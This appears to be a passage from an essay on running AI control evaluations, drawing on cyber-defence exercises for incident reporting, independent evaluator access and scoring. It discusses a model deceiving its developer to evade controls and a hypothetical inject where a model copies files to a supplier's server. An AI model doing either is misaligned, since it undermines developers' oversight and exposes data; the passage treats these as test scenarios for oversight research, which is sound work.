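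California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out. An attack that goes as planned in a control evaluation should therefore create no duty to report under this part of the law, so organisers who want to test notification have to invent an incident.

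They could do so with an inject. Suppose the blue team learns at 10:00 that a model has copied files to a supplier's server. The team has to decide whether the law requires a report, who should receive it, and when the reporting period began. Judges could give points for identifying the right authority and deadline and for stating clearly what remains uncertain, and deduct points for any claim inconsistent with the log. If one hour of play stands for a day, New York's 72-hour deadline becomes three hours, which fits into an afternoon. As with the legal tasks, every team should receive the same incident.

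### Who keeps the score

The white team at Locked Shields is separate from the blue teams. In a control evaluation, the developer may own the model, the safeguards and the log, and it has a commercial interest in a good result. Outside assessors can reduce this conflict of interest if they are free to see the evidence and publish what they find.

Outside evaluators' rights differ widely. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions. Anthropic has since announced "employee-like access" for a METR team (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), and Boero reports that the company can't veto the team's conclusions (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

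Anthropic can still remove evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence was missing. Readers of a control score would need the same disclosure, because a miss rate means little if they don't know what the attackers tried.

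Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that gives the research nonprofit access to selected OpenAI models and internal tests. Under its terms, OpenAI approves the staff, may ask for redactions, and bars results about models it uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes. Transluce can therefore warn people with authority over the company, but the terms mention no power to stop a model.

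Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic's objection that assessors also can't read the company's internal chat. This is a serious gap for a control evaluation, since the chat may be the best record of how staff responded to an alert. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

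### A checklist for organisers

The items are in the order organisers would have to decide them, and each begins with a problem from a cyber exercise or contest. Advice marked "Inference" comes from those events and has not been tested directly in AI control.

1. Locked Shields teams in 2021 shared the totals that revealed a ranking the organisers had withheld. Decide whether the score is for ranking, training or measurement, and design what you publish to match. *Inference.*

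2. A student contest in 2012 deducted 25 points for a sensitive file, whatever it contained. Set a price for each level of harm before anyone sees the results. *This follows from the arithmetic, since every formula sets some price.*

3. Some Locked Shields teams locked their systems down too tightly. Calculate the score of a defender that blocks everything and of one that blocks nothing, and change the formula if either wins. *This also follows from the arithmetic.*

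4. Blue teams have replaced websites with static copies that looked right and did nothing. Have people use the finished work. *Tests of AI agents support this, because their patches often interrupted the service.*

5. A team in South Korea blocked the marker that proved a theft and left the data exposed. Make test targets look like ordinary data, so that protecting one means protecting the other. *Inference.*

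6. Successful attacks were too rare in the Cyber Grand Challenge final to make early patching worthwhile. Use attackers of different strengths and let them revise their attempts. *A test of one AI defence supports this, because it did worse against attackers who could adapt.*

7. One Locked Shields team's report was more than an hour out about a fuel spill. Take times from the log. *Inference.*

8. Players kept struggling with broken machines because a revert would lose them points. Charge a mistaken halt only for the work it interrupts. *Inference.*

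9. Locked Shields teams can earn full marks for legal advice that their technicians never read. Give every team the same incident to escalate, and check whether anybody acted. *Inference.*

10. Half a grade in legal work could have changed the order of the top two teams in Tammsoo's 2024 figures. Publish the number of attacks and the margin of error beside the score, together with a list of what the developer withheld. *The need for a margin follows from the statistics; the list is inference.*
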